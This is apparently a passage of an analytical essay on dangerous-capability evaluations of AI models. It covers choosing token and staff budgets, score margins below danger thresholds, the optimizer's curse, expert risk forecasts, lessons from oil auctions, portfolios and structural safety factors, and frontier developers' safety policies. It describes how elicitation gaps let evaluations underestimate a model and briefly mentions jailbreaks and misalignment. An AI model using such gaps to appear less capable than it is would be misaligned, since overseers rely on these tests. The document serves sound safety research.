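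AISI and Irregular suggest another approach, which is to choose the budget with the lowest *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. That makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost, but it has a serious flaw as a stopping rule for safety tests. It ignores A, so the evaluator would stop at the same point whether a miss cost a thousand dollars or a billion. The optimizer's curse also applies, since the lowest point on a noisy curve is likely to be one where the model happened to succeed unusually often.

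### Converting a score margin into tokens

Log-linear returns give a simple way to judge a score margin. Dividing the margin by the number of points gained per doubling gives the number of doublings it covers:

budget multiple covered = 2^(margin ÷ points per doubling)

Suppose a model scores 39% with 10 million tokens. The score margin described earlier sets the danger threshold at 50% and requires safeguards from 40%, so the model passes without them. At 5.4 points per doubling of tokens, it needs about two doublings to gain the 11 points that would bring it to 50%. It would therefore reach the danger threshold for anyone who lets it use 41 million tokens per attempt, which costs around $10 on AISI's tasks.

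At the faster rate, the ten-point margin covers 1.9 doublings, or attackers who use up to 3.6 times the tested budget. At the slower rate of 3.4 points per doubling, it covers up to 7.5 times. An evaluator who expects attackers to use 100 times the tested budget would need a margin of 36 points at the faster rate, and so would have to apply safeguards to any model that scores above 14%. Testing with more tokens would be cheaper than restricting so many models.

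A margin that is wide enough today may be too narrow for the next generation of models, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which here means how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes such tasks 80% of the time. For the strongest models on AISI's hacking tasks, the estimated horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 when the token budget rises from 2.5 million to 50 million. Over the past year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster when measured at the larger budget. A test with a fixed token cap therefore underestimates each generation by more than the last, and a fixed score margin covers fewer doublings of the token budget.

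AISI responds by testing at several budgets and looking for a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a larger budget no longer helps a model solve harder tasks. That will work for a benchmark like HealthBench. On the simulated network attacks, however, performance had not plateaued even at 100 million tokens, so the evaluator still has to decide when to stop.

### A precise score can still be far too low

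Evaluators can waste money by repeating a test long after its result is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* describes optstop, a software package that ends a test once the score is precise enough. It computes a *credible interval* as results come in, a range that should contain the model's true success rate with 97% probability. By default, optstop ends the test when that range is less than five percentage points wide. It can stop earlier if the range has almost stopped narrowing.

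Its author, Toby Pilditch of AISI, tried optstop in nine settings, using question sets and writing tasks on which models did badly, moderately or well. He ran about 2,000 trials in each setting and recorded when optstop would have ended the test. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the shortened tests gave scores within 0.6 percentage points of the full tests' scores on average.

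Stopping early is riskier when a model almost never succeeds, because a single success can show that it has the capability. As a safeguard, when the success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the real interval has to be under one percentage point wide. In a simplified calculation where all tasks share one success rate and the prior is flat, an evaluator could stop after about 70 failures in a row without the safeguard and about 350 with it. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was around 5%, too high to trigger the safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately.

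The interval only describes how the model performs with the prompts, tools and token budget that the evaluator chose. In AISI's example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens, 2,000 independent attempts would estimate that score to within about one percentage point either way. The same model might score 30% with 50 million tokens, but more attempts at 2 million would only make the evaluator more certain of the 5%. Pilditch calls the interval width a precision target rather than a guarantee of accuracy. In one set of simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

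Evaluators could help close the elicitation gap by using the savings for better elicitation. Pilditch's average saving was 81%, which would allow about five times as many tokens per attempt. At 5.4 points per doubling, that would raise the measured score by about 13 points. The savings may be smaller for long hacking attempts, because their results are usually pass or fail, and in Pilditch's tests pass-or-fail scoring saved less than scoring on a continuous scale.

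### Picking the best set-up

Elicitation usually means trying several set-ups and reporting the one that scores highest, which brings in the optimizer's curse directly. Suppose an evaluator tries ten combinations of prompts and tools that are all equally good, with a true success rate of 40%, on 50 tasks each. The standard error of each score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.069

or 6.9 percentage points. The highest of ten independent estimates lies 1.54 standard errors above the truth on average, so the best set-up appears to succeed about 51% of the time, 11 points too high. If all ten set-ups face the same 50 tasks, their scores will tend to rise and fall together and the inflation will be smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 7.5 points.

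For a dangerous capability, this error is on the side of caution, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The eleven-point inflation is about what two doublings of the token budget would add in AISI's example, so it might cancel out some of the elicitation gap. Evaluators shouldn't rely on this, because the inflation depends on the number of set-ups and tasks and the gap depends on what attackers can do, so there is no reason for them to match.

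Also, the curse affects only the estimated rate. If one of the ten set-ups produces a working exploit, the model can produce that exploit, even if every other attempt failed.

Scoring the chosen set-up on fresh tasks removes the inflation, as cross-fitting does. With ten equally good set-ups, the fresh score will average 40%. When set-ups differ in quality, the fresh score is still an unbiased estimate for the chosen set-up, but that set-up may not be the best one. If the true success rates vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 7 points, about the same size as the noise, the chosen set-up succeeds about 48% of the time on average, and the best about 51%. An attacker with more time to experiment could find a better set-up, so even the fresh score slightly underestimates what the model can do.

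### Forecasts of the probability and the loss

Biology is the best-studied case for both p (the probability of the capability) and L (the loss from missing it). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at fixing problems in laboratory experiments.

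Most of the experts surveyed didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. An evaluator who took p from these experts would have set it much too low.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical help. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of a randomized trial were released. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI access to complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

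The same forecasters disagreed widely about the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) got similarly wide ranges when he tried to turn test results into expected deaths. He multiplied estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die. He considered a future in which AI lets an extra 10% of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters then gave their own estimates.

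| Source | Quantity | Median | Range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues | Yearly chance of a large outbreak | 0.3% | 0.005% to 1% (middle half of forecasters) | 200 |
| Righetti | Expected deaths per year | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 (90% range) | 250 |
| Righetti's reviewers | Expected deaths per year | 8,000 | 550 to 250,000 (90% range) | 450 |

If these ranges came from log-normal distributions, the standard deviation s would be about 3.9 for Parry and colleagues' forecasters, 1.7 for Righetti and 1.9 for his reviewers. All three are more than twice 0.76, the value at which the plug-in rule stopped beating fixed effort in one case of the worked model.

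The 3.9 measures disagreement between individuals, though, and the median of 77 forecasts is probably more accurate than one picked at random. After Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's results and each other's forecasts, the range became much narrower and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasts may have converged partly because people learned something and partly because they moved toward the group, which would reduce the spread without reducing the error.

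With ranges this wide, confusing a median with a mean causes a large error. If Righetti's 14,000 deaths is the median of a log-normal distribution with s = 1.7, the mean is about 58,000, four times as large.

These forecasts don't measure L directly either, because L is only the harm that finding the capability would have prevented. The survey of 46 experts comes close to estimating that. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if AI companies also had to protect their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The difference is 0.85 percentage points a year, or at least 850 expected deaths. But a developer that discovers a dangerous capability can't pass a screening law, and other companies' models may have the same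 capability, so one developer's L is probably smaller.

The value chosen for L can greatly change how much testing is recommended. Righetti puts the extra harm in his scenario at about $100 billion a year, 100 times the $1 billion in the worked model. If p stays the same, using his figure raises the recommended testing from 16 weeks to 34 under the exponential curve, and 100-fold under log-linear returns.

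Estimates for cyberattacks are no more certain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different attacks, each built from the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. Nine human experts estimated how AI would change these numbers for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For the other eight attacks, the estimates came from language models simulating experts. Both groups estimated the ransomware case, and they agreed closely on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

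Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. The human experts became more uncertain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, so estimates of L are likely to be worst for the models that evaluators most need to assess.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

No one appears to have directly measured the miss probability for a real dangerous capability. AISI's curves show how many test tasks a model solves, which would equal the chance of finding a dangerous capability only if the tasks were a fair sample of what attackers need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. These experiments also don't measure how many capabilities every known technique would miss, which sets the floor in the worked model.

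Data on staff time are almost as scarce. AISI varied the token budget while keeping the techniques simple, whereas a week of elicitation in the worked model includes people thinking of new tools and ways to fine-tune. METR's 2024 experiment comes closest to measuring that work, but METR compared a few versions of an agent and didn't record how the gains accumulated week by week. An evaluator has some evidence for choosing a token budget but has to guess how many weeks of staff time to add.

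There are also no verifiable data connecting benchmark scores to changes in real attacks, according to Murray and colleagues, so they had to ask experts. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the missing link between test scores and harm the main gap in the evidence, and says it is unclear whether current tests overstate or understate the risk.

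Without a record of true losses, evaluators also can't measure s, the size of the error in A. Shrinkage and the effort margin both depend on s. The spread of expert forecasts is the closest substitute, though it leaves out mistakes the experts share.

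## Records from other fields: fixed rules against optimization

Oil companies and investors have records of what their estimates led to, which AI evaluators lack. Structural engineers have long argued about whether to use fixed margins or calculated risks, and they have a way to combine the two.

### Oil leases

When the US government sells the right to drill in a stretch of seabed, companies submit sealed bids and the highest bid wins. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, argued that the winner tends to be whichever company has most overestimated the oil. They wrote that the industry had earned a lower return in the Gulf of Mexico since 1950 than a local credit union would have paid. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reviews their evidence and later research.

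The companies agreed so little that the highest serious bid for a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and sometimes 100 times. In a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Thaler notes that these figures fit the winner's curse but don't prove that anyone bid irrationally.

Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1983) examined the outcomes of 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969. Of these, 62% were dry, 16% produced but lost money, and 22% were profitable. With future income discounted at 12.5% a year, the average lease lost $192,128, even though the oil price rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which no bidder could have expected.

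Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) studied the same lease sales and found that the companies would have made a profit even if the oil price had only kept up with inflation, using a discount rate of 5% after inflation and several other different assumptions. It is therefore unclear whether the winners lost money, but there is better evidence that many of them bid too much. For each of 18 companies or groups of companies, Hendricks and colleagues estimated the most profitable constant by which it could have multiplied all its bids while its rivals bid as before. The constant was below one for 12 of the 18, and the median was 0.68. Texaco would have done best by bidding 15% of what it actually bid.

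That constant is a fixed margin, since it takes the same percentage off every bid. For many of the companies, the best constant would have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The optimizer's curse probably inflates these estimates, because Hendricks and colleagues chose each constant with hindsight and scored it on the same leases. The right discount varied widely between companies. A standard cut of a third would have been far too small for Texaco and would have made some other companies lose tracts worth having.

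In an auction, an oil company has one estimate for each tract and its rivals' bids determine which tracts it gets, whereas an evaluator has an estimate for each level of effort and picks one. In both cases the selected estimate tends to be too favourable. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, confirmed with a formal model that this happens to winning bidders even when their estimates are right on average. A bidder who overestimates a tract pays too much for it, even if the tract is as good as any other, but an evaluator who overestimates one of three equally good elicitation plans loses nothing by choosing it.

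A bidder's correction should also grow with the number of rivals, because the highest of many estimates is further from the truth. Volunteers in an experiment by Kagel and Levin (1986) instead bid more aggressively when they faced more rivals. In groups of six or seven, they lost $0.88 per auction, when the best strategy would have earned them $4.68. An evaluator working alone has no rivals to allow for, so the oil companies' best discounts don't show how large a margin for elicitation should be.

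(Release decisions could resemble an auction more closely. If several developers test similar models, the one whose tests found the least may release first and with the fewest safeguards.)

The experiments Thaler reviews also suggest that people are slow to learn about the curse even when they get feedback. In one of them, the player offers to buy a company worth anything from $0 to $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the player. The owners know the value and accept any offer that at least matches it. An offer of $60 loses money on average, though it looks sensible. The owners accept it only if the company is worth $60 or less to them, so the companies they sell are worth an average of $30 to them and $45 to the player, who loses $15 on average. Every offer above zero loses money on average for the same reason. Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll (1987) had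 69 business students play 20 rounds for money and told them the result after each one. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less.

Managers from construction firms that regularly bid for contracts did no better than students in a laboratory auction. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1987) think the managers had learned rules of thumb that protected them at work but didn't carry over to an unfamiliar setting. This is mildly encouraging for fixed margins, because a rule can protect people who don't know why it works. But the managers' rules came from a trade in which a firm that keeps underbidding goes bankrupt, and no comparable pressure has shaped the margins that AI evaluators use.

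### Equal weights against optimized portfolios

Finance has the most direct comparison of a fixed rule with optimization. In *mean-variance optimization*, an investor estimates each asset's average return, how much that return varies and how it moves with the returns of the other assets, then calculates the split of money with the best balance of return and risk. With 25 assets, this takes 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances, or 350 estimates. The fixed rule, known as 1/N, divides the money equally among N assets and needs no estimates.

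DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 models on seven datasets. The models were mean-variance optimization and extensions of it that aim to reduce estimation error. DeMiguel and colleagues chose the weights from past returns and scored them on later ones. They used three measures:

- the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns
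- the *certainty-equivalent return*, which is the guaranteed return the investor would accept in place of the risky one
- turnover, or how much the investor has to trade

None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of them. Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that optimization would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

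A rough calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose an asset returns 0.5% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After ten years (120 months), the standard error of the estimated average is 5/√120, or 0.46 points, which is almost as large as the average. After 3,000 months it is 0.09 points. With only ten years of data, the optimizer puts the most money into assets that did well, many of them by luck.

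*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replied that the inputs were at fault. Researchers had estimated expected returns from short, recent samples, which often gave implausible figures. The paper found that optimized portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones even with naive inputs, as long as the inputs were plausible.

A recent retest partly supports them. In *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison on six of the datasets, using returns up to 2023. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for the basic optimizer and for 1/N.

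| Dataset (number of assets) | Optimized and scored on the same data | Optimized on the previous ten years | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors (11) | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| US industries (11) | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Country indexes (9) | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Broad US portfolios (3) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value (21) | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| The same groups plus three other portfolios (24) | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

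The first column of results shows the optimizer's apparent performance on the data it was fitted to, where it beat equal weights on every dataset. When it could use only the information available at the time, it lost to equal weights on four of the six. Part of the drop is the optimizer's curse, and the rest comes from poorly estimated weights and trading costs. A version that uses shrinkage did better than the basic optimizer on all six datasets but still lost to equal weights on the same four.

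Gelmini and Uberti tested 12 of the original study's alternatives to equal weights on each dataset, which makes 72 comparisons. The number of statistically significant wins on the Sharpe ratio depended on how much data the alternatives could use:

| Data used to choose the weights | Significant wins out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Previous five years | 8 |
| Previous ten years | 19 |
| All earlier data, starting with ten years | 24 |

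At the 10% significance level, luck alone would produce about seven wins, so the result with five years of data is very weak evidence. Longer periods helped. On the industry data, the basic optimizer's Sharpe ratio rose from 0.06 to 0.39 when it used all earlier returns instead of the last ten years. The original study had found only five wins with ten years of data, and Gelmini and Uberti attribute the increase mostly to more volatile markets. No method won on every dataset and measure. One did very well on the industry data, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.34, but scored −0.01 on the dataset with 24 assets. An investor would have had to know in advance where to use it.

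Whether optimizing beats equal weights seems to depend on how well the investor can forecast. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimizing, and gain from considering more assets. Those who can only extrapolate from a few years of prices are better off with equal weights. This agrees with the worked model, where fixed effort did better when the noise in the estimates was much larger than the real differences between AI systems.

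Equal weights resemble fixed effort, but they are easier to get right. An investor who divides $1,000 equally among 25 assets has to put $40 in each. An evaluator who treats every model alike still has to choose how many weeks to spend on each, and the portfolio studies don't show how to avoid choosing far too few.

The portfolio results also make optimizing effort look worse than it is. The formula for expected loss has four or five inputs, not 350, and the evaluator chooses a single number. A portfolio optimizer has far more room to go wrong, because a small error can lead it to bet heavily on one asset and against another. On the industry data, the basic optimizer would have traded about 154 times the portfolio's value every month. An evaluator can't do the same, because testing time on one model can't go below zero to free up extra weeks for another.

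Investors limit this damage in ways that evaluators could copy. On the industry data, banning bets against an asset cut monthly trading to about a fifth of the portfolio's value and raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.06 to 0.14. On the dataset with 24 assets, where optimization had worked well, the same ban lowered the ratio from 0.42 to 0.22. Setting a minimum and maximum number of weeks for elicitation would probably help similarly when the estimates are bad and hurt when they are good.

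Another approach is to estimate less. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) points out that in theory adding assets can only help, but each one adds weights to estimate and so more room for error. Platanakis (2020), in *Horses for Courses*, favours optimizing the split between broad asset classes and using equal weights to select stocks. An evaluator could similarly sort models into risk classes and fix the testing effort within each.

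### Safety factors and target reliability

An engineer choosing a beam estimates the load it will carry and picks one whose estimated strength is some multiple of that load. This multiple, called the *safety factor*, allows for weak steel, unexpectedly heavy loads and mistakes in the calculation. In *probabilistic design*, the engineer instead treats load and strength as uncertain and calculates the probability that the load will exceed the strength.

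*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that engineers should use the probability of failure instead of a safety factor, which is the ratio of strength to load. Strength and load both vary, so the ratio varies too, and no single value of it has any engineering significance. Structures with the same safety factor can therefore differ greatly in how safe they are.

Suppose load and strength follow independent bell curves with averages μ(load) and μ(strength) and standard deviations σ(load) and σ(strength). The number of standard deviations between the average beam and failure is the *reliability index*:

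β = (μ(strength) − μ(load)) / √(σ(strength)² + σ(load)²)

The probability of failure is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its average. If strength varies by 10% and load by 20%, a beam needs a safety factor (average strength divided by average load) of 2.07 to keep that probability at 1 in 10,000. The table shows what happens if engineers also use 2.07 for other loads.

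| Standard deviation of the load | Chance of failure with a factor of 2.07 | Factor needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its average | About 1 in 600,000 | 1.75 |
| 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 2.07 |
| 30% | About 1 in 600 | 2.44 |

Modern building codes combine the two methods. The code committee chooses an acceptable probability of failure, calculates the reliability of a range of typical structures, and adjusts the safety factors until the results are as close to the target as possible. Codes usually have separate factors for loads and for materials, because some vary more than others. Engineers can then multiply by the published factors without calculating any probabilities. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) describes these everyday "semi-probabilistic" rules as simplifications of a full reliability analysis.

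So a safety factor can be the result of an optimization that experts have done once for everybody else. The effort margin in the worked model was similarly derived from the size of the error in A. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, by Clausen and Cantwell, treats such rules as methods for reaching a decision, not as standards of what makes a decision right. Clausen and Cantwell suggest that people use the rules because they are simple and because some judgements can't wait for better data.

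Calibration covers only the uncertainties included in the calculation. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but in most applications the uncertainties are too large for it to give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. Vrouwenvelder notes that a Bayesian analysis should in principle cover every uncertainty, but that engineers still rely on other precautions, such as designing structures to be robust.

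Nuclear power is a closer match to AI testing for dangerous capabilities, because severe accidents are rare and designers can't learn much by counting them. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Guidance for the Definition and Application of Probabilistic Safety Criteria* (2010), numerical safety goals help in interpreting a risk assessment and tend to make it more realistic. But the industry usually avoids applying them strictly, because the assessments contain many different uncertainties.

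This debate is mostly about method, and engineering seems to have no equivalent of the portfolio studies that counts failures among structures designed each way. The debate supports a division of labour more than it shows that fixed factors produce better results.

A score margin is like a safety factor in that both leave a gap between the estimate and the point of danger. Evaluators could calibrate a score margin in the same way if they knew how much later elicitation raises scores. Suppose past gains averaged 11 points with a standard deviation of 6, and the danger threshold is 50%. If safeguards apply from 40%, a model scoring just under 40% has a 57% chance of being above the danger threshold. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a margin of 11 + 1.64 × 6, or about 21 points, so safeguards would apply from 29%.

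For a chance of 1 in 10,000, as in the beam example, the margin would be about 33 points. That figure depends on the bell curve being accurate for very rare cases, and evaluators have tested far too few models to check this. They could still calibrate a margin to a modest target such as 5%, and add other safeguards in case the curve is wrong.

Attackers are another reason not to copy the engineers' numbers. Wind and traffic load a structure the same way wherever its weakest beam is, but someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the prompt or tool that works best, and may gain far more from it than the average gain in the records.

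### How little a clean record reveals

Investors see new returns every month, and engineers can inspect thousands of standing structures, but an evaluator who relied on disasters for feedback would learn almost nothing. In the worked model, 2% of AI systems have the dangerous capability, and at the best level of effort the test misses 2% of those, or one in 2,500 of all systems. If the evaluator underestimates A by a factor of ten, the shorter test misses 20% of the systems with the capability, or one in 250 of all systems.

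Suppose two evaluators each test ten systems a year for five years, one using the right estimate and the other using the low one. The first has a 98% chance of missing nothing, and the second has an 82% chance. A clean record therefore favours the better evaluator by odds of only 1.2 to 1. Even this assumes that somebody notices every miss, but a miss might cause no harm for years, or cause harm that nobody traces back to the model.

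In AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*, Capen recalled that his team of oil engineers trusted its bidding model because it made reasonable predictions of how many leases the company would win and how much it would spend. The team could check those predictions soon after a sale, long before anyone knew how much oil the tracts held.

Evaluators could do something similar by fine-tuning harmless capabilities into 50 test models and asking a team that doesn't know what they are to find them. A team that misses 2% would overlook about one of the 50, and a team that misses 20% would overlook about ten, so evaluators could see the difference within months. Planted capabilities may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, so the result would be only a rough guide to m(e). It would also give no information about L, just as Capen's predictions gave none about how much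 oil was in the ground.

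## Written rules: the margins evaluators and regulators have adopted

AI evaluators and developers had to write their rules without long records of past results. Some rules include a specific number, such as a testing budget or a gap below the danger threshold. These numbers come from schedules, costs and judgement, not from estimates of expected loss.

### METR's example protocol

In 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether an AI agent could carry out a serious harmful task from start to finish on its own. The testers first use practice tasks to improve the agent's prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They then score it on other tasks, which would take a skilled person between one minute and 256 hours.

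METR sorts the tasks into seven levels, each covering tasks about four times as long as the level below. The testers average the success rates within each level and add up the seven averages to get L. The score is a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

An agent that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none at the last two, has an L of 3.34 and an H of 1.7 hours.

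Before comparing H with a danger threshold, the developer adjusts it for what the model could do after further training or some months of extra elicitation. This adjustment is a score margin. METR left its size open, since it had only rough measurements of the elicitation gap, but it did fix several other numbers:

| Rule | METR's reason |
|---|---|
| Tokens for each task worth at least twice what a person would cost | This mostly rules out agents that could compete with people on price, and agents rarely made good use of much more |
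| 95% confidence that the score is below the threshold | This limits noise, and a stricter figure would add little because the main doubt is where the threshold belongs |
| About a month of testing, for less than $2 million | A month is a tolerable delay, and ten rounds a year would cost $20 million, which even the smallest frontier developers could probably afford |

One of the reasons for METR's token rule is out of date, since AISI's experiments show that agents now make good use of much larger budgets. The rule itself has held up better because it gives longer tasks the larger budgets they need. If a skilled person costs $100 an hour, an eight-hour task gets at least $1,600, enough for 26 of AISI's most expensive attempts. A fixed ratio to human cost adapts to the task and to falling token prices, which a fixed token cap doesn't.

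The ratio may still be too low for some threats, because an attacker might pay far more than twice the cost of an expert if no expert will do the work. METR conceded that a model could be worrying at a higher price, and suggested something like ten times the budget for tasks such as building a bioweapon, where one success is enough.

METR chose the $2 million limit because it was affordable, but the worked model can be used to find what stakes would justify it. At $0.1 million a week, the limit buys 20 weeks of elicitation. Under the exponential curve, that is the best budget if A, the expected loss with no test, is about $59 million. Under log-linear returns of 3.4 points per doubling, it is the best budget if A is about $41 million. So the limit is reasonable when the expected loss is in the tens of millions of dollars. If a miss would cost $100 billion and p is still 2%, the best budget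 is $3.4 million under the exponential curve and $98 million under log-linear returns.

METR also dealt with one form of the optimizer's curse. If the 95% interval for the score includes the threshold, the developer can treat the model as over the threshold or keep rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval is below it. Each repetition gives the model another chance to pass by luck. A model exactly at the threshold has a 2.5% chance of passing after one round, but about a 7% chance if the testers check after each of five rounds and stop at the first pass. METR therefore asks for "a correction for early stopping". One simple correction is to use a 99% interval at each of the five checks, which keeps that model's total chance of passing at or below 2.5%.

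### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The AI developer Anthropic (2023) quantified its score margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out when the company would strengthen its safeguards or pause. It measured the margin in *effective compute*, meaning training computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the danger threshold, and planned to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

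The testing schedule determined the size of the buffer. A model that barely passes one test can grow fourfold before the next, so a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 for training that continues during testing.

That leaves little room for a missed capability. Some elicitation techniques improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training computation would, so a new one found by outsiders after the test could use up most of the buffer or exceed it.

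Anthropic allowed for known techniques separately. It would count a model as dangerous if the model could do the harm after extra fine-tuning, tools or prompting that cost less than 1% of the model's training cost. That limit is $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion. Under log-linear returns the best budget is proportional to A, so a fixed percentage would suit every model if the expected loss also rose in proportion to training cost, but nobody has shown that it does.

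In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. It had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because it had no technique that could predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

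The company dropped both numbers the same month. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that specific methods can go out of date and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer. The next table compares the original rules with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and in version 3.4.

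| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin below the threshold | Factor of six in effective compute | Informal forecasts of how much results will improve before the next round | No number |
| Elicitation | Techniques costing less than 1% of training | Enough to extrapolate to "realistic attackers" | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |
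| If a model may be dangerous | Pause training if safeguards aren't ready | Treat it as over the threshold unless the evidence shows otherwise | Explain publicly whether the benefits justify the risks |

Anthropic was right that it couldn't defend a factor of six, but not knowing the right margin isn't a reason to have none. In the worked model, the optimal effort margin grows as the estimates get worse. Informal forecasts also vary with the forecaster, so a margin based on them contains some of the noise it should protect against.

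Version 2.2 partly made up for this by making the stronger safeguards the default. Anthropic would apply them unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, so poor evidence led to more caution. An evaluator can use such a default without estimating L, the loss from a missed capability, but does need a standard for what evidence is sufficient. In version 2.2, the chief executive and one other officer decided that standard.

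GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, changed that commitment. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable models in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and cannot make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. It can still choose to pause at other times.

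Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In the expected-loss model, this is an argument for a lower L, because L counts only preventable harm. If five companies have equally dangerous models, each may conclude that its own safeguards would prevent almost no harm, and all five could reason correctly yet leave the whole danger in place.

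The newer policy does require something closer to an expected-loss estimate. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a report on the risks of its models and whether their benefits justify them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states that "expected harm from known misalignment is low", but an evaluator would need more than the word "low" to set a testing budget. (*Misalignment* means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.)

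### Other developers and regulators

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework have the same basic structure as Anthropic's policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without safeguards, then tests whether a model has them. Developers have more freedom to decide how much risk to accept and how much testing is enough.

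*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere's policy to 34% for Anthropic's (before its 2026 rewrite), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can calculate the right margin the way building-code committees calculate safety factors.

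The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard in a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could do better without inventing new practices.

*Responsible Scaling*, from the policy institute IAPS, tentatively suggests filling this gap by setting thresholds by the yearly risk from a model before safeguards, with the lower threshold at one-hundredth of the upper one. If the upper threshold is 1 in 10,000 a year, the lower one is 1 in a million. That would make the tolerance explicit, but the thresholds would be hard to apply. Parry and colleagues' forecasters differed by a factor of 200 or more on the yearly chance of a large outbreak, so one expert could put a model above the upper threshold while another put it below the lower one.

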